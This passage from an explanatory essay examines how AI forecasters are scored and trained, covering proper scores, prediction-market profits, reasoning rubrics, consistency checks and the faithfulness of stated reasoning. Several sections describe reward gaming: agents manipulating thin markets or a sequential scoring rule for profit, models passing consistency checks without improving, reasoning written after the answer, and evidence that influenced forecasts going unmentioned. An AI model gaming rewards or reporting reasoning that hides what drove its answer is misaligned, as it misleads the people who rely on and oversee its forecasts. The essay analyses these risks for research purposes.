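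In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) knew of no meaningful competition that had adopted either method, and they think an important reason is that both rely on chance. Their own method involves no lottery and compares each forecaster with the most accurate combination of the other entrants' forecasts. If an event had a 5% chance and happened, a forecaster who said 6% would score badly against the outcome but well against a combined forecast of 4%. On real forecasting data, the method's scores predicted forecasters' later performance better than ordinary scores did. As a training reward, the method would reduce noise, but it could penalise a model for using information the other forecasters had missed.

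AI training seldom needs any of these methods. Organisers offer a single large prize because it attracts publicity and avoids many small payments. Neither reason applies to a reward that exists only inside a training program, so a trainer can give every forecaster its own score. GRPO without its scaling step already works almost the same way as the lottery, since it compares each score with the group's average. Witkowski and colleagues also warn against dividing each score by the sum of all scores, because that sum depends on the outcome. GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes overconfidence for the same reason.

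Rank can still affect models indirectly. If a developer trains many versions of a model and releases the one that ranks highest on a leaderboard, the choice will favour versions with more variable scores over steadier versions of equal skill.

### What a trader's profit rewards

Suppose a contract costs $0.60 and pays $1 if an event happens, and a trader believes the chance is 70%. A trader that stakes a fraction f of its wealth on the contract multiplies its wealth by 1 + ⅔f if the event happens and by 1 − f if it doesn't.

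A trader that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth chooses f to maximise

0.7 ln(1 + ⅔f) + 0.3 ln(1 − f).

The maximum is at f = ¼. With that stake, the trader ends with 1.167 times its starting wealth if the event happens and 0.75 times if it doesn't. These figures equal 0.7/0.6 and 0.3/0.4, the trader's probability for what happened divided by the market's. The logarithm of its growth is therefore its log score minus the market's. A trader that maximises log wealth also reveals its belief through the size of its stake. At this price, it stakes 2.5% of its wealth if its belief is 61% and 97.5% if its belief is 99%.

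A trader that maximises expected profit instead stakes everything, because each dollar staked returns about $1.17 on average. It would do the same if it believed 61% or 99%, so its bet shows only whether its belief is above or below the price. If its beliefs are correct and it makes ten such bets in a row, it has a 97% chance of losing everything and a 3% chance of ending with 165 times its initial wealth, which gives an average of 4.7 times. An agent trained on raw profit would learn to bet this way.

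Log wealth avoids the problem, but if the model can't choose which questions to bet on, training on it gives the same updates as training on the log score. The price is the same for every rollout on a question, so subtracting its log score shifts every reward by the same amount, and GRPO removes that shift when it subtracts the group's average. A market mainly contributes a supply of questions, a demanding standard of comparison and, if the agent can choose its bets, a reason to look for questions on which the price is wrong.

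### Paying for improvements to a forecast

Ordinary markets need people willing to take each side of a bet, and obscure questions may not attract enough of them. Robin Hanson, an economist, designed the *market scoring rule* to work with even a single trader. A sponsor posts an initial probability, which anyone can replace with a new one. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of their new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. If the difference is negative, the trader pays that amount. The table shows three traders raising a forecast in turn from 50% under the log score.

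| Trader | Change | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% to 60% | 0.18 | −0.22 |
| Second | 60% to 70% | 0.15 | −0.29 |
| Third | 70% to 90% | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| **Total** | 50% to 90% | 0.59 | −1.61 |

The second trader's payments are the logarithms of 1.167 and 0.75, the growth figures from the market example. Each trader's payment depends on its own report and on an earlier forecast it can't change, so a trader who acts once does best by entering its true belief. Copying the current forecast earns nothing. The intermediate forecasts cancel when the payments are added up, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the first forecast to the last. If the first forecast is 50%, the sponsor can lose at most ln 2, about 0.69, times the amount it has chosen to pay per point.

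A trainer could use this rule with a group of AI agents that forecast in turn, including on questions with no public market. The guarantee of honesty weakens if agents can trade repeatedly. An agent could push the forecast the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then earn a larger reward for correcting it.

### Copying the market price

A model given a good market price can get a good Brier score by repeating it. The effect is large on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute that takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In the main competition, entrants see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entries, found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market price on the due date. None scored significantly better after a correction for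 the number of tests.

Comparing entrants with the due-date price is harsh, because that price was more accurate than the older one they saw. But about 75% of the entries on the leaderboard also scored no higher than they would have by copying the older price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without a price, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it unchanged, so on average their adjustments made their forecasts less accurate.

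In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) found a similar result across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Leading models added almost no information to the price, and the amount didn't grow with model size. Skilled human forecasters, who could also see the prices, added about ten times as much in the one round with human forecasts.

A model that learns to trust the market price during training may learn little about weighing evidence, and most of the questions Shulman cares about have no market. Hiding the price from the model helps, provided that the price doesn't appear in its search results. Metaculus similarly hides professionals' forecasts in its contests between people and bots so that the bots can't copy them. Subtracting the market price's score from the model's doesn't help, because it leaves the training updates unchanged.

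### Manipulation, thin markets and private information

A trader may want to change a price for reasons unrelated to the contract's payout. For example, a candidate might buy contracts on their own victory to look more popular. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders to push a price up. The other traders compensated, and the price remained about as accurate as before. Hanson and Oprea later argued that manipulators can make a market more accurate, because the money they lose gives other traders a reason to gather information.

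Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, point out that such laboratory studies use few markets and usually have students trade on abstract questions. They ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users, where traders bet play money that they could convert into real donations to charity. In each of 817 markets, they chose at random whether to raise the price by 5 percentage points with a bet, lower it by 5 points with a bet, or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

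Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more activity or an equivalent market on another site were less affected. A second experiment gave broadly similar results in markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their bets worked partly because they were small, since a 5-point change still leaves a plausible price. An earlier experiment by Colin Camerer at racetracks found that the effect of large random bets vanished within about 20 minutes. However, he cancelled his bets before the race, and bettors at the track probably agreed more closely on what the odds should be.

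Manipulating a thin market costs little. Manifold's software sells shares from a reserve, and the price depends on how many *yes* and *no* shares the reserve contains. If it holds 100 of each, the price is 50%, and raising it to 55% takes a bet of about 10.6 units. If 50% was the right probability, the manipulator loses only about 0.5 units on average. But if a trainer rewarded agents for the current value of their holdings, the same bet would earn a profit of about 0.5 units, because the shares would be valued at the new price of 55%. Trainers should therefore reward agents only after the question resolves, though even then a trader who can affect the event might profit by bringing it about.

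Profit also rewards private information. Someone who has seen a company's unpublished accounts can make money on a market about its earnings without being good at forecasting. An AI agent trained on profit would learn to seek secret information, exclusive data and faster news as well as to reason better. Such access doesn't help with questions whose answers nobody has. A trader also gains by hiding what it knows until it has finished buying, whereas a proper score gives a forecaster no reason for secrecy.

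### How AI agents trade

Some AI traders do not act on the probabilities they state. In a contest organised by Stair AI (2026), 56 agents bet on Polymarket throughout the 39-day football World Cup. Over 103 matches, 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their stated probabilities. In 24% of bets, the agent went against the outcome that its reasoning most supported.

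The first figure suggests that many agents' stated probabilities were better guides than whatever determined their bets, so training that improved only those probabilities might not improve the bets. The second figure is less telling because it may include some sensible bets. For example, an agent that gives a team a 70% chance should bet against it if the price is 80%. Stair AI sells tools for auditing agents' reasoning, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. All the matches also came from one tournament.

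Profits from real trading are harder to interpret. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that FutureSearch let its AI choose bets on Kalshi and gained 6% on $100,000 in about three months. A developer at Preseen, another forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. With so many traders on a market, a few will make fortunes by betting heavily and getting lucky, so one spectacular return is weak evidence of a forecaster's calibration. Preseen's own system did not finish in the top five of the tournament the article describes.

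### Where AI forecasters stand

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as skilled people over periods of a few months. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. On questions from markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

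The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare scores from different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with one old set of human forecasts. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

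In September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had won. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only four months. Bots can't win money in the cup but have a separate tournament (Metaculus, 2026). People share the cup's prize money in proportion to their points, which gives them less reason to exaggerate than a single prize would. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), on the blog Telling the Future, a forecaster who works with Preseen compares such successes to exhibition results and says they fall short of a stringent head-to-head contest.

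Metaculus's FutureEval series is closer to such a contest. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions at the same time, and the organisers combine each team's forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' score relative to the professionals', where zero means equal performance.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
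| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), though the sample could easily miss a small difference between the teams in either direction. In spring, for example, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37 on 99 shared questions. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. Adding weaker bots also hurt the bot team, which scored −12.08 when it included all 274.

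### What the winning systems used

These results show that AI systems can forecast well, but they are weak evidence that rewarding forecasts during training made them good at it. Until early 2026, when Mantic published its training experiment, its tournament systems used models that had received no forecasting training.

Later winners show little sign of a change. According to its developer, GreeneiBot2, the top bot in the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, sent questions to general-purpose models, gathered evidence with several commercial search and research services, and combined multiple runs. Metaculus reports this description but doesn't endorse it as an explanation of the bot's success. Jeffrey Liang, who won the summer Metaculus Cup, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on computing and data. That budget could have paid for some training, but not much.

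Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers from the previous autumn's tournament and concluded that when everyone uses leading models, the software around the model makes a much larger difference. This software searches for evidence, splits up questions and combines forecasts. Metaculus's own bots give a range of models a fixed prompt and often a news summary. They had reached the top ten in earlier tournaments and came first in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026.

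A few systems near the top use specially trained models. In July, the company Torchcast held the top three places on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which covers only questions generated from data such as share prices. Torchcast combines its own trained models with commercial ones, so its ranking can't show how much the training contributed. Lightning Rod (2026), whose researchers developed the *Future-as-Label* method, reports that its small model Foresight V4 performed strongly beside much larger ones. This evidence is more relevant, but it comes from the company that sells the model, and comparing different systems still can't isolate the effect of training. Developers could measure that effect by entering a model trained on outcomes and the model it started from in the same live tournament, within otherwise identical systems.

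## Scoring the habits of reasoning behind a forecast

A trainer can use proper scores and market profits to grade a forecast only after the event resolves. Shulman also suggested grading the reasoning behind the forecast, which a trainer can do immediately and on any question. This helps only if reasoning that earns good grades tends to produce accurate forecasts, and if learning to earn good grades makes a model more accurate.

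### From written rules to a reward

Shulman's account in his 80,000 Hours interview amounts to a procedure with five steps:

1. People write candidate rules of reasoning in ordinary language.
2. A model reasons about resolved questions, and a second model judges how well each piece of reasoning follows each rule, as in constitutional AI.
3. Researchers measure which rules go with accurate forecasts.
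4. They keep a small set of the rules that work.
5. Trainers reward reasoning that follows this set, including on questions whose answers nobody knows.

One of his candidate rules is to ask whether a judgement would stay the same if the interested parties changed places. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a left-wing minister lied about a donation. A trainer could swap the political parties in the evidence, ask again, and lower the grade if the answer rose to 60%. The rule can be wrong, because one party may have a worse record of honesty. Researchers would therefore need step 3 to find out whether following it helps on average.

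Another rule is to state hypotheses before looking at the data. Shulman's evidence comes from science, where roughly half the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now offer *Registered Reports*, agreeing to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. He says these studies hold up about as often as they should, though researchers might turn to outright fraud if every journal worked this way.

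When it is too late to state hypotheses in advance, he suggests running every reasonable analysis of the data and checking how much the answers vary. Five choices with three defensible options each allow 243 different analyses, and reporting only one of them could easily introduce bias.

Shulman wants the final set of rules to be as small and simple as possible. An enormous rule book could contain the answer to every test question, and a model that followed it would seem to reason very well. Even a short text can do this, because the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions fit into 125 bytes, about the length of a sentence. A rule that looks simple can also encode answers. For example, "Expect the incumbent to lose" would do well on questions from a year in which most incumbents lost.

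Researchers could also pick bad rules by chance. If they tested 1,000 rules on 100 yes-or-no questions, and every rule was no better than a coin toss, the best would still get about 66 right. Testing the chosen rules on new questions, preferably from a later period, guards against both problems.

### Teaching the habits to people

The best evidence that a short list of habits can improve forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training and others to none.

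By the third year, the training covered ten habits under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first was to find a *comparison class*, a group of similar past cases that shows how often such events happen. The rest of the first half covered hunting for information, adjusting forecasts, using statistical models, holding post-mortems on past forecasts and selecting the right questions. The second half was about politics and covered knowing the powerful people, knowing the norms of institutions, seeking other perspectives and allowing for wildcards.

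| Year and training | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13, both combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14, CHAMPS KNOW | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15, CHAMPS KNOW | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These Brier scores use the same 0-to-2 scale as Ye and colleagues' experiment. Each group had between 97 and 205 forecasters. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained forecasters were more able to begin with. However, the analysis left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer, and training may have affected who attempted more than that.

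The experiment gives much weaker evidence about which habits matter. In the first year, one group learned about comparison classes, averaging and statistical models, while another learned to imagine scenarios and question assumptions. Both improved by about the same amount. The third year's training added the political half of CHAMPS KNOW, and the gains shrank, but the questions and many of the forecasters had also changed. Trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often, averaging 4.27 forecasts per question in the third year, compared with 1.90 for the untrained group. This extra attention probably explains part of their advantage.

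### Grading people on their reasoning

Training only recommends good habits, whereas Shulman's procedure would reward a model for using them. The Good Judgment Project tried something similar with people. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. The project judged some by how well their written reasoning followed CHAMPS KNOW (*process accountability*) and others by their accuracy (*outcome accountability*). The researchers argue that outcome accountability has long-term benefits when conditions are uncertain and changing.

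*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) reports average accuracy for trained forecasters that year, on a standardised scale where higher is better and zero is average.

| Trained forecasters | No process grading | Process grading only | Process and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
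| Working in teams | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Process grading alone brought no improvement in either row. Combining it with accuracy grading may have helped people working alone, but each group of them had only 82 to 92 people, so the difference could be partly luck. Process grading did make people write more. Those working alone averaged 62 words per explanation with it and 46 without it.

This is the closest human parallel to a reward for reasoning, and it is discouraging for a trainer who wants to stop scoring outcomes altogether. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasters had already learned the habits and a person can add a base rate to an explanation after choosing a number. Models can do this too, and the next section discusses that problem.

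### Habits that go with accuracy

Step 3 of the procedure is to look for rules that correlate with accuracy, but a correlation can be a bad guide to what a trainer should reward. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which CHAMPS KNOW habits they had used. Their average standardised error was 0.17 when they ticked comparison classes, 0.37 when they ticked nothing, and 1.04 when they ticked post-mortems. Chang and colleagues think post-mortems look harmful because people usually hold them after a mistake. Rewarding a model based on these correlations would teach it not to examine its errors.

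People also describe their own reasoning poorly, so Karvetski and Meinel's team trained a program to detect comparison classes in written explanations. For example, one forecaster judged the chance of a North Korean missile test by speculating about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another looked to past events and noted when the last such test had taken place. In the fourth year, the program's ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.33, compared with 0.15 for the ticked boxes.

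Over all four years, accuracy correlated with the use of comparison classes (0.32) and with *dialectical complexity*, or weighing conflicting perspectives (0.28). In a separate 2019 tournament with 485 online workers, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.20. Giving many reasons for one side (*elaborative complexity*) was a less reliable sign of accuracy.

The program recognised comparison classes mainly from words such as "average", "past" and "last". A language model can instead judge what an explanation means. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) described 60 patterns of reasoning, such as oversimplifying a complex situation, and predicted whether each would go with better or worse forecasts. GPT-4o then scored each of 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project on a three-point scale for every pattern.

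To turn 60 scores into one, they used *LASSO regression*. It chooses a weight w for each pattern's score s to minimise

Σ(accuracy − Σws)² + λΣ|w|,

where the first sum runs over the explanations and the others over the patterns. The final term penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, so it carries out Shulman's step of keeping a small set.

The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The correlations were 0.16 and 0.46 on an independent set of forecasts made after GPT-4o's training data ended, so they didn't depend on the model having seen the outcomes in training. More than 90% of the statistically significant correlations for individual patterns were in the predicted direction.

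A correlation of 0.19 explains less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. It is low partly because single outcomes involve luck, which would hold down the correlation even for a perfect measure of reasoning. The seasonal correlation is higher because averaging removes much of this luck, but it also reflects stable differences between people. Able forecasters may both write better explanations and make better forecasts, in which case teaching someone to write like them would do little to improve that person's forecasts.

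The score also identified poor forecasters better than it identified the best ones. Used as a reward, it might stop a weak model from making crude mistakes but teach a strong one little.

On the explanations that people had also rated, human ratings were less correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts (0.07) than the language model's score was (0.23). The human graders strongly favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy on a given question. Training a model on a reasoning score built from human ratings could therefore teach it to be long-winded.

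Researchers can test whether a habit *causes* accuracy in a model by running the kind of experiment the Good Judgment Project ran with people. In his Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, Finnveden suggests telling different systems to use different strategies, checking that they do so, and comparing their forecasts. Some prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) include such instructions, for example to start with similar past events and their base rates. Experiments like these need no volunteers and could test one rule at a time, which the CHAMPS KNOW training did not do.

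### Forecasts that contradict one another

A trainer can detect some faults in a model's forecasts without knowing any outcomes. If a model gives a Democrat and a Republican each a 60% chance of winning the same election, the two forecasts can't both be right. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures such contradictions by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from them.

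The trader earns the improvement in log score, as under Hanson's market scoring rule. Suppose the model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, and the trader changes these to p and 1 − p. The trader's profit is

ln[p² / (a(1 − b))] if the event happens, and

ln[(1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b)] if it doesn't.

The trader guarantees itself the most by choosing p so that the two are equal. The profit is then

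V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)],

which is zero when a and b add up to 100%. If the model says 60% and 60%, the trader moves both to 50% and earns 0.041 whoever wins. Contradictions count for more near certainty. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.010, while forecasts of 89% and 1% give 0.057, even though both pairs miss 100% by ten points.

Paleka and Sudhir's team applied this method to ten logical rules and to forecasters built from eight language models. They then compared each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score, using one set of questions from Metaculus and Manifold and another generated from news. A positive correlation means forecasters with more contradictions were less accurate.

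| Check | What should hold | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two-step conditional | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both events | P(A and B) fits P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same question, same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
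| Expected evidence | P(A) = average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B), weighted by the chance of each | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks tracked accuracy well on both sets, but some other checks barely tracked it on at least one set. Better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, which explains some of the correlation. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the correlations for all ten checks combined.

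The more important test for training is whether making a forecaster more consistent also makes it more accurate. The researchers built a version of GPT-4o-mini that generated and answered related questions, then adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they had corrected for, but did not reliably improve on other checks or forecast more accurately.

The benefit might be hard to see because it is small. Suppose the forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 110%. Lowering each by 5 points improves the average Brier score by exactly 0.0025, whether or not the event happens. In general, if the sum differs from 1 by g, splitting the correction equally between the two forecasts improves the score by only g²/4. Removing this kind of contradiction always helps, but most of a forecaster's error comes from other sources.

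A forecaster can also be consistent but uninformed. Ben, who gave every day a 50% chance of rain, would pass the checks for opposites, paraphrase and expected evidence. He would fail the conditional check, because he would also give a 50% chance to two events both happening. If each has a 50% chance regardless of the other, the chance of both is only 25%. This may be one reason that check was a better guide to accuracy.

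Consistency checks are still valuable for distant questions. The same team wrote 3,000 checks about events up to 2028, and a developer could use them immediately to test whether a model's long-range forecasts are consistent with one another. The researchers warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to pass them without becoming more accurate.

### Predictable changes of mind

A rational forecaster expects new evidence to change its forecast, but doesn't expect the forecast to rise or fall on average. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance but expects its forecast to average 80% after it reads a report, it should already say 80%. This is because the probability of an event equals the average of its probabilities after each possible piece of evidence, weighted by how likely that evidence is. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

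He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this fact to test whether models reason towards what they already believe. They record a model's belief before and after some reasoning on many questions, then fit the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which should be close to zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that high starting beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. With a slope of 0.1, the gap between a belief that starts at 80% and one that starts at 20% grows by 6 percentage points on average.

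The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Another model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the confidence it expressed. When the models used a chain of thought, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject had positive slopes. The average slope for each step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped, as the average across all the experiments was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

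The higher figure for opinions fits Byrnes's argument that motivated reasoning does the most damage where mistakes have no quick consequences. But the three subjects differ in many other ways, and nobody knows whether anything like a motive influenced these models' reasoning.

In forecasting, slopes further from zero went with worse Brier scores. At a slope of zero, the Brier score was slightly better than that of always answering 50%, and at a slope of 0.04 it was slightly worse. These forecasters were weak, so the relationship may not hold for today's strong ones. He et al. found no such relationship for paper reviews and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to show it. The expected-evidence check in the previous table tests the same principle on a model's stated conditional probabilities, and it was one of the worst predictors of accuracy.

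The score can also mislead. A model that never updates its forecasts in response to evidence has a slope of exactly zero. And if a model's first guesses are not extreme enough, good reasoning should make them more extreme, which would improve accuracy but give a positive slope.

He et al. suggest turning the score into a training objective but leave this to future work. A trainer would have to calculate the score over a batch of questions, because it is a slope and can't be calculated from a single rollout. The trainer would probably also need to reward accuracy, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by never updating.

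### Reasoning scores used in training

Few researchers have trained forecasters on reasoning scores. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (July 2025) proposed using a language model to judge the reasoning, in addition to rewarding outcomes. It suggested training the judge on experts' choices between pairs of explanations, but acknowledged that nobody yet knew which methods would work.

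*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete experiment. Its forecaster, built on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, researches a question in stages. At the end of a stage, it writes notes with its current probabilities, its evidence, a record of its searches and what to investigate next. The software then deletes the pages the forecaster has read, and the next stage starts from the notes.

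Another model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage without access to the outcome. It uses a rubric of 15 criteria, each worth up to 2 points, that cover the search, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the accuracy of the notes. The reward for a stage is its total score divided by 30, so a score of 24 gives a reward of 0.8. If the stage contains a serious fault, such as an invented fact or a leaked outcome, the reward is −1.

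The researchers first trained the model to imitate examples of this way of working. They then used the rubric reward to train one version with GRPO and another with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains a *critic* to estimate how much reward will follow.

| Version | Brier score, ForecastBench (229 questions) | Brier score, Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
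| with the note-taking software | – | 0.193 |
| after imitation training | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| after rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| after rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Human reference | – | 0.134 |

With PPO, the model beat much larger ones, including GPT-5.5, on both question sets. This is the first good sign that a reward that ignores outcomes can improve forecasts. On the Polymarket questions, though, most of the improvement came from the software and imitation training. PPO, which uses a critic, also gained more than twice as much on ForecastBench as the other algorithm did with the same rubric. The main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on outcomes, so it can't show whether grading the reasoning works better than grading the forecast.

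Chai and colleagues argue that outcomes are a poor training signal because they can't reveal bad reasoning. They checked 150 forecasts on 30 live questions by hand and found errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes of probability. Forecasts with these errors were on the right side of 50% about as often as those without. This result also raises a doubt about the rubric, since penalising the errors shouldn't improve forecasts if the errors do no harm. But the check could have missed a real effect on calibration, because being on the right side of 50% is a crude measure and 30 questions are very few.

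They also prove that grading each stage can give the same average update as grading the final outcome, with less noise. The proof assumes that the grade for a stage equals the reward the model can expect at the end. Step 3 of Shulman's procedure would have to establish whether any rubric comes close to meeting that assumption. Chai and colleagues designed their rubric themselves, so their experiment mainly tests step 5.

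### Whether outcome training would build the classifier anyway

Byrnes thought Shulman's classifiers might be redundant because the AI he expects would have a critic and an actor, which chooses what to think and do. If good forecasts earn the reward, the critic will learn to recognise the habits of reasoning that lead to them, and the actor will learn to follow those habits. He acknowledged that the classifiers might be less redundant for other kinds of AI.

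Most of the outcome-trained forecasters described earlier were instead trained with GRPO, which has no critic, so nothing in their training estimates the value of a line of reasoning partway through. Outcome training can still strengthen good habits, because rollouts that use them tend to score higher. But the results so far are mixed. Much of the improvement in Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules came from lower bias, and Singh and colleagues' football model began to reason incoherently.

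Even a good critic estimates the expected reward, which depends on more than the quality of the reasoning. With a Brier reward, an honest forecaster can expect a much higher reward on a near-certain event than on a toss-up, so the critic will give a high estimate at the start of an easy question, however badly the model reasons. The change in the estimate after each paragraph is a better sign of what that paragraph contributed. The critic will also use anything else that predicts the reward, such as a question's topic or the fact that most questions in the training set resolve no.

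The main argument for written rules concerns questions whose outcomes never arrive. A critic can produce estimates for these too, but it is hard to tell whether they rely on good reasoning or on quirks of its training questions. Finnveden wants researchers to learn lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. He contrasts such lessons with a 100,000-word prompt that gives good results for reasons no human can work out. People can consider whether a lesson about analogies should still hold for events decades away, but they would have no basis for judging whether the prompt would still work.

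Written rules also let people with opposing politics agree on a standard before they know which conclusions it will support. Researchers can test each rule separately, drop any that fail, and try to break the whole set with a model trained to deceive.

These advantages are smaller in practice than they sound, because a language model has to apply the rules. Anyone can read a rule against oversimplifying, but the judge's internal workings determine what counts as too simple, and they are as hard to inspect as a critic's. Developers can at least compare the judge's decisions with those of people or other models.

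Byrnes's objection is strongest for short-range forecasts. Finnveden himself expects future systems to forecast the next day's news largely with rules of thumb that they learn from vast numbers of outcomes and can't easily put into words. He would look for explicit strategies in forecasts of one to twelve months, where outcomes are scarcer, and apply them to longer-range forecasts, which have no outcomes to train on. The Good Judgment Project's data fit this division. When forecasters had a record from the previous year, that record predicted their accuracy better than Karvetski and colleagues' language-model score did, but the score needs only one written explanation and no record.

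## Whether stated reasoning shows how a forecast was made

A reasoning score can improve forecasts only if the reasoning a model writes helps to produce its forecast. Suppose a model settles on 70% while processing the question, then writes a paragraph to support that number. If a trainer rewards paragraphs that mention base rates, the model can learn to add a base rate and still answer 70%. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* when it reflects the process that produced the answer.

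*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows that models solving school mathematics problems often write invalid steps and still reach the correct answer, especially on harder problems. The experiment gave the models no incentive to hide how they reached their answers.

### Changing the evidence

Raphaël Sarfati, Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari and colleagues ran the most detailed test of forecasters' reasoning in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (July 2026). They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which the company Eternis built from Qwen3-8B using reinforcement learning on forecasts. The model answered questions from Chandak and colleagues' OpenForesight set, usually with five news articles in the prompt, and stated its confidence in each answer.

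The researchers removed one article at a time and compared the new forecasts and reasoning with the originals. In 460 of 1,303 comparisons, the model's average confidence moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between attempts at the same prompt. Across all comparisons, the rank correlation between the change in confidence and the change in wording was only 0.22.

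The 23% is a rough figure, because each average came from only three attempts. If attempts at the same prompt had a standard deviation of 7 points, two averages would differ by more than 5 points about 38% of the time even if no article were removed. In the experiment, 35% of the pairs differed by that much, so some of the apparent effects may be due to chance. Wording is also a crude measure of reasoning, because replacing "likely" with "unlikely" reverses an argument but barely changes the text.

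In a second test, Claude Sonnet wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The forecaster was influenced by the article and cited it on 81% of questions, and mentioned it but was not influenced by it on 15%. On 12 questions, the article influenced the forecaster but was not mentioned. These were 2.9% of the questions where the article had an effect. A question counted as mentioning the article if any of three attempts did. Counting each attempt separately raises the 2.9% to 3.8%.

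The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that models hide real evidence eight times as often as false evidence. The tasks also differ, because a model can easily cite an article in front of it but can't cite one that is missing. A citation also indicates only that an article played some part in the forecast, not how much.

### Forecasts made without reasoning

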